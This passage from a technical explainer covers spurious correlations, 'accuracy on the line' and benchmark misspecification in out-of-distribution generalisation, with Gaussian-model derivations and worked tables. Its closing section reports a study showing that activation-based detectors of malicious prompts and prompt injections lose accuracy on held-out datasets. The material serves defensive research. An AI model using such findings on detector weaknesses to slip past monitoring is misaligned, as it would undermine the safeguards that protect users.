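A second finding seems even harder to reconcile with the theory. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on many datasets and found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the models fell close to a straight line. This pattern, called *accuracy on the line*, held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and training durations. It was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization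 Failures from Spurious Correlations* that researchers have often taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

A spurious feature raises accuracy in training and lowers it after its correlation with the label reverses. In the Gaussian model, this makes the best classifiers in distribution the worst elsewhere only in some sets of classifiers.

### Deriving the line from the Gaussian model

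The *probit* of an accuracy is the number t for which a standard normal variable falls below t with that probability. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of 1 and 98% has a probit of about 2. By the error formula, a linear classifier's accuracy at θ has the probit M(θ)/S, which splits into two parts:

probit of accuracy at θ = u + θv

where u = ⟨w_c, μ_c⟩/S and v = ⟨w_s, μ_s⟩/S

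We call u the *core alignment* and v the *spurious alignment*. Both include the standard deviation S, so a classifier that puts less weight on uninformative features can raise both.

The table shows six invented classifiers. A, B and C differ only in core alignment, and D, E and F only in spurious alignment.

| Classifier | u | v | Accuracy at θ = 1 | Accuracy at θ = 0.5 | Accuracy at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
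| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 81.6% | 77.3% | 61.8% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| C | 1.4 | 0.3 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 86.4% |
| D | 1.0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| E | 1.0 | 0.6 | 94.5% | 90.3% | 65.5% |
| F | 1.0 | 1.2 | 98.6% | 94.5% | 42.1% |

From A to C, accuracy rises in every column, even after a full reversal. From D to F, it rises at θ = 1 and θ = 0.5 but falls at θ = −1.

For any set of classifiers, the covariance between the probits at a training value θ₁ and a test value θ₂ is

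Var(u) + (θ₁ + θ₂) Cov(u, v) + θ₁θ₂ Var(v)

When θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −1, this is Var(u) − Var(v). Models that do better in distribution then tend to do better after the reversal if the models vary more in core alignment than in spurious alignment, and worse if they vary more in spurious alignment. Across the six classifiers, the correlation between the probits is 0.94 when the test value of θ is 0.5 and −0.46 when it is −1. The correlation changes sign at θ = −0.37, so it could still be positive on a benchmark that partly reverses the spurious link.

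Models can lie exactly on a rising line even when they all rely heavily on the background and lose much of their accuracy when its correlation with the label reverses. If they share the same ratio r = v/u and differ only in how much weight they put on uninformative features, each model's probit at θ is (1 + θr)/(1 + r) times its probit at θ = 1. With r = 0.5, a full reversal (θ = −1) divides every probit by three. A model with 97.7% accuracy drops to 75% and one with 84% drops to 63%, so their ranking is unchanged.

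Miller and colleagues propose a different Gaussian explanation, in which the shift changes the covariance of the data. In the simplest case, a worse camera doubles the noise in every feature. M stays the same and S doubles, so every linear classifier's probit halves. All classifiers then lie on a line with slope one half, however much each uses the background, so such a benchmark measures sensitivity to noise and can't show whether a classifier relies on spurious features.

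The opposite pattern doesn't require a reversal. In the earlier worked example, a higher spurious weight lowered error at θ = 1 but raised it at θ = 0. Those classifiers had no uninformative features to drop, so more weight on the background always reduced their core alignment.

### Which shifts can reveal reliance

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they call a benchmark misspecified if models that use all the correlations in their training data still generalise well to its test data. ERM will do well on such a benchmark. Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and conclude that accuracy on the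 line disappears when these conditions hold.

An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. The spurious correlation must either reverse out of distribution or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. In the Gaussian model, one can calculate how large the change must be by asking when the core-only classifier beats the ERM classifier. Let x be the strength of the spurious evidence in training relative to the core evidence:

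x = θ₁² (‖μ_s‖²/σ_s²) / (‖μ_c‖²/σ_c²)

With one training environment, the ERM classifier's probit at θ is (1 + xθ/θ₁)/√(1 + x) times the core-only classifier's. ERM is therefore worse when

θ < θ₁ / (1 + √(1 + x))

The threshold is half the training value when the spurious evidence is very weak, 0.31 times the training value when x = 4, as in the worked example, and 0.09 times when x = 100. A benchmark can therefore test reliance on the spurious feature without reversing the correlation, but weakening it slightly is not enough.

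The same comparison applies when θ stays fixed and the spurious feature becomes noisier. ERM is then worse if the noise variance grows by a factor of more than 2 + x (six in the worked example).

When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line, which suggests they are misspecified for this purpose. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of naturally occurring shifts. The researchers also found spurious correlations in Civil Comments, which contains two million public comments from news sites. To find better test data, they recommend looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change who gets a chest X-ray and so alter correlations that had been stable for years.

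Chest X-rays also show why a misspecified benchmark can be dangerous. In one dataset, many images of collapsed lungs include a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that detects the tube will score well at any hospital with the same practice, but it may miss patients with untreated collapsed lungs, who most need the diagnosis.

*OoD Bench Quantifying and Understanding Two Dimensions of Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) makes a related distinction between *diversity shift* and *correlation shift*. Many older datasets mainly contain diversity shift, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. Coloured MNIST contains correlation shift because the link between colour and label flips between training and test. In the Gaussian model, only correlation shift is a change in θ.

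On Coloured MNIST, ERM fails as predicted, but the result depends on the training environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts from the usual three environments, in which colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. Adding an environment with 70% agreement left a very large accuracy gap between the worst and the typical environment, whereas adding one in which colour usually disagreed with the label made the accuracies much more similar.

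The formula for the relative spurious weight explains the difference. When the reversed environment is the test environment, the original training data have an average θ of 0.7. The extra environment with 70% agreement lowers this average only to 0.6, whereas one with 20% agreement lowers it to 0.27. A test suite that includes reversed environments in training can make ERM look robust.

Accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark is misspecified. In the worked example at θ = 0.2, below the threshold of 0.31, classifiers that all weight the two features in the ratio 1 to 2 but put different amounts of weight on uninformative features lie exactly on a rising line. The best of them has an accuracy of 79% at θ = 0.2, while the core-only classifier has 84%. Relying on the background therefore does reduce accuracy under this shift, but an audit that uses the line as its test can detect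 this only if its models differ in how much they rely on the background.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained models. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy would select classifier F from the table, even though F has the lowest accuracy of the six after a reversal. Stanford HAI reports the researchers' similar warning that selecting models on evaluations unlike the intended use may reinforce reliance on spurious correlations.

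### Subsets where the pattern breaks

A benchmark's average can rise with in-distribution accuracy even if some of its examples become harder for better models. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such examples. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same training environments.
2. Record each model's in-distribution accuracy, and whether it classifies each out-of-distribution example correctly.
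3. Choose a subset size and search for the subset of that size on which the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is lowest.
4. Check the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

There are too many subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a number between 0 and 1. It adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to the chosen size.

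For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few models with extreme accuracies cannot dominate it.

| Test data | Share of examples in subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
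| Civil Comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS (sketches) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-ray subset is the only one that contains more than half of its test set. The paper gives that subset's correlation as −0.60 elsewhere, but both figures are clearly negative. With 70% of the X-rays instead of 77%, the correlation is −0.83.

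Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions. That is true for the chest X-rays and most other datasets. For hospital 5 and PACS, however, the rank correlation on these subsets is positive, so the negative figures for those two probably depend on a minority of unusual models.

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Random subsets usually kept the positive correlation. Small subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so OODSelect does not merely select hard or mislabelled examples. The result also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used models from different network families.

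In the camera-trap data, the examples the method left out resembled the training pictures, such as daylight pictures of bobcats in the centre of the frame. Those it selected included infrared pictures and partly hidden bobcats. The chest X-ray subset had almost the same share of healthy patients as the full test set (39% and 38%), but more patients labelled with miscellaneous conditions of the lung's lining (68% and 61%). The subset and the full test set also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of support devices. These differences suggest that the subset is not arbitrary, though they do not identify the feature that misled the models.

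The size of a subset is a poor measure of how many examples a spurious feature affects. Suppose that 10% of the test examples have a reversed background (θ = −1) and 90% have the usual one (θ = 1). Classifiers D, E and F have accuracies of 84%, 92% and 93% on the full test set, but 84%, 83% and 76% on a subset made up of all the reversed examples and one and a half times as many usual ones. The ranking is reversed on this subset, which contains 25% of the test examples, although only 10% of the test examples have a misleading background.

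The example also involves no shift. If the training data contain the same 10% of exceptions, an ordinary in-distribution test set has such a subset too. A negative correlation on a selected subset is good evidence that the more accurate models rely on a feature that misleads them there, but weaker evidence that the feature's link to the label differs between the training and test environments. Running OODSelect on in-distribution test data and comparing the subset sizes would help show whether the link differs.

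### Are harmful reversals rare?

The opposing view is that accuracy on the line describes the world correctly. Cows mostly stand on grass, and hospitals mostly treat collapsed lungs in the same way. If most new environments keep most correlations, a model that uses them all will usually be the best. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues mention a version of this argument, that a correlation is not spurious if it holds in aggregate. They reply that some correlations, such as the one between gender and occupation, persist because a bias persists. A model that relies on such a correlation can score well in every environment and still fail the people who do not fit the pattern.

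This reply is a good reason to report errors by group, but part of the objection still holds. If the association is equally strong everywhere, it is not spurious in the sense of the Gaussian model, which requires θ to change. The harm then comes from minimising average error when a minority differs from the majority.

The benchmarks support a limited version of the opposing view. Shifts large enough to reverse the overall ranking of models seem to be uncommon in the datasets researchers have collected. But this is weak evidence of how common they are in deployment, because nobody drew the test environments at random from the places where people deploy models. PACS, for example, uses sketches as a test environment because they were available and looked different from photographs, not because some particular correlation changes in them.

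Three kinds of evidence would help to settle the matter:

- **The spread of θ.** Researchers could label a suspected feature, such as the background, in hundreds of natural environments and estimate how often its link with the label falls below the threshold at which ERM loses to the core-only classifier.
- **A comparison with less reliant models.** If reversals are rare, ERM should beat a model retrained on balanced groups in nearly every unselected environment. If they are common, it should often lose.
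- **Models with deliberately varied reliance.** Training the same network on data with different majority fractions would change mainly its spurious alignment, which is the quantity that ordinary collections of models may hardly vary.

There is already evidence that the choice of models matters. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study of inverse correlations, which found that, on a fraction of real-world datasets, a more diverse selection of models revealed patterns other than a strong positive correlation. This fits the covariance formula, in which Var(v) can grow while the data stay the same.

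However, an inverse pattern can have different causes. In an experiment in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2025), larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy with or without label noise, but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy when the labels were noisy. It is therefore worth checking the labels for noise before attributing an inverse line to the models' choice of features.

### Measurements of the gap in 2026

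ERM still fails badly when the test data break the correlation. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained classifiers on three of the four groups in Waterbirds, CelebA and Coloured MNIST, and tested them on the fourth, a minority group. Their method also uses unlabelled examples from the minority group. It trains against the worst case over mixtures of several estimated classifiers and over small changes to those examples. The table gives accuracy on the minority group.

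| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO, without the missing group | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Method of Kim and colleagues | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
| Group DRO, with labelled examples of the missing group | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Leaving the minority group out of training is a harsher test than the usual one, in which the group is rare but present. If training includes no waterbirds on land, every land background belongs to a landbird, and ERM has no counterexamples to learn from. The failure is worst on Coloured MNIST, where colour is easy to read and, in the original version, shape predicts the label unreliably. This fits the formula for the relative spurious weight.

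DANN, an older method, tries to make the features of the training and test data indistinguishable. It did worse than ERM on the two photographic datasets. Kim and colleagues explain that matching the overall distributions often aligns the background, gender or colour instead of the features that determine the label.

The success of the paper's own method calls for some caution. The missing group has only one label, so a classifier could raise its accuracy there by predicting that label more often. Each method's settings were also chosen using a few labelled examples from the test environment. Without those examples, the paper's method had accuracies of 83.3%, 76.0% and 4.9%. On Coloured MNIST, only labelled examples of the missing group made a large difference.

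Researchers chose the spurious features in these three datasets or built them in. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the gap in a task where nobody had planned a spurious feature, the detection of malicious prompts to language models. Such prompts include requests for harmful content and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model reads. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, about 105,000 prompts in all, and trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of several language models.

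The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random benign one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the others, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

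The fall in AUC to 0.912 is large on the scale of the Gaussian model. If the scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, the mean of y × score would have fallen from 1.9 standard deviations to less than 1, and the error rate would have risen from about 3% to 17%. The measured error on held-out datasets was 18%.

On six datasets with their own test sets, accuracy fell by 1 to 25 points when that dataset was missing from training. On the largest of the six, it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%.

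Dataset format is an obvious candidate for the spurious feature. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so a classifier that recognises a dataset by its format can often infer the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 89% accuracy from the activations and 97% from a sparser version of them. But the gap also appeared among five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and benign prompts, where it averaged 12.5 points.

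Fomin tried seven common remedies, including reweighting, class balancing and a method that penalises features that identify the source dataset. None closed the gap, and their effects on overall performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset caused the largest loss, lowering accuracy by 34 points on one held-out dataset, though it raised accuracy by 21 points on another. In the Gaussian model, the core and spurious means lie along separate directions, so removing the spurious one does not reduce accuracy once the correlation has gone. Here the directions that identified the dataset seem to overlap with those that identified an attack, so removing them also removed useful information.

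Fomin does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Deleting 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. A held-out dataset may also contain kinds of attack that the others lack, which would reduce the accuracy of even a classifier with no spurious features.
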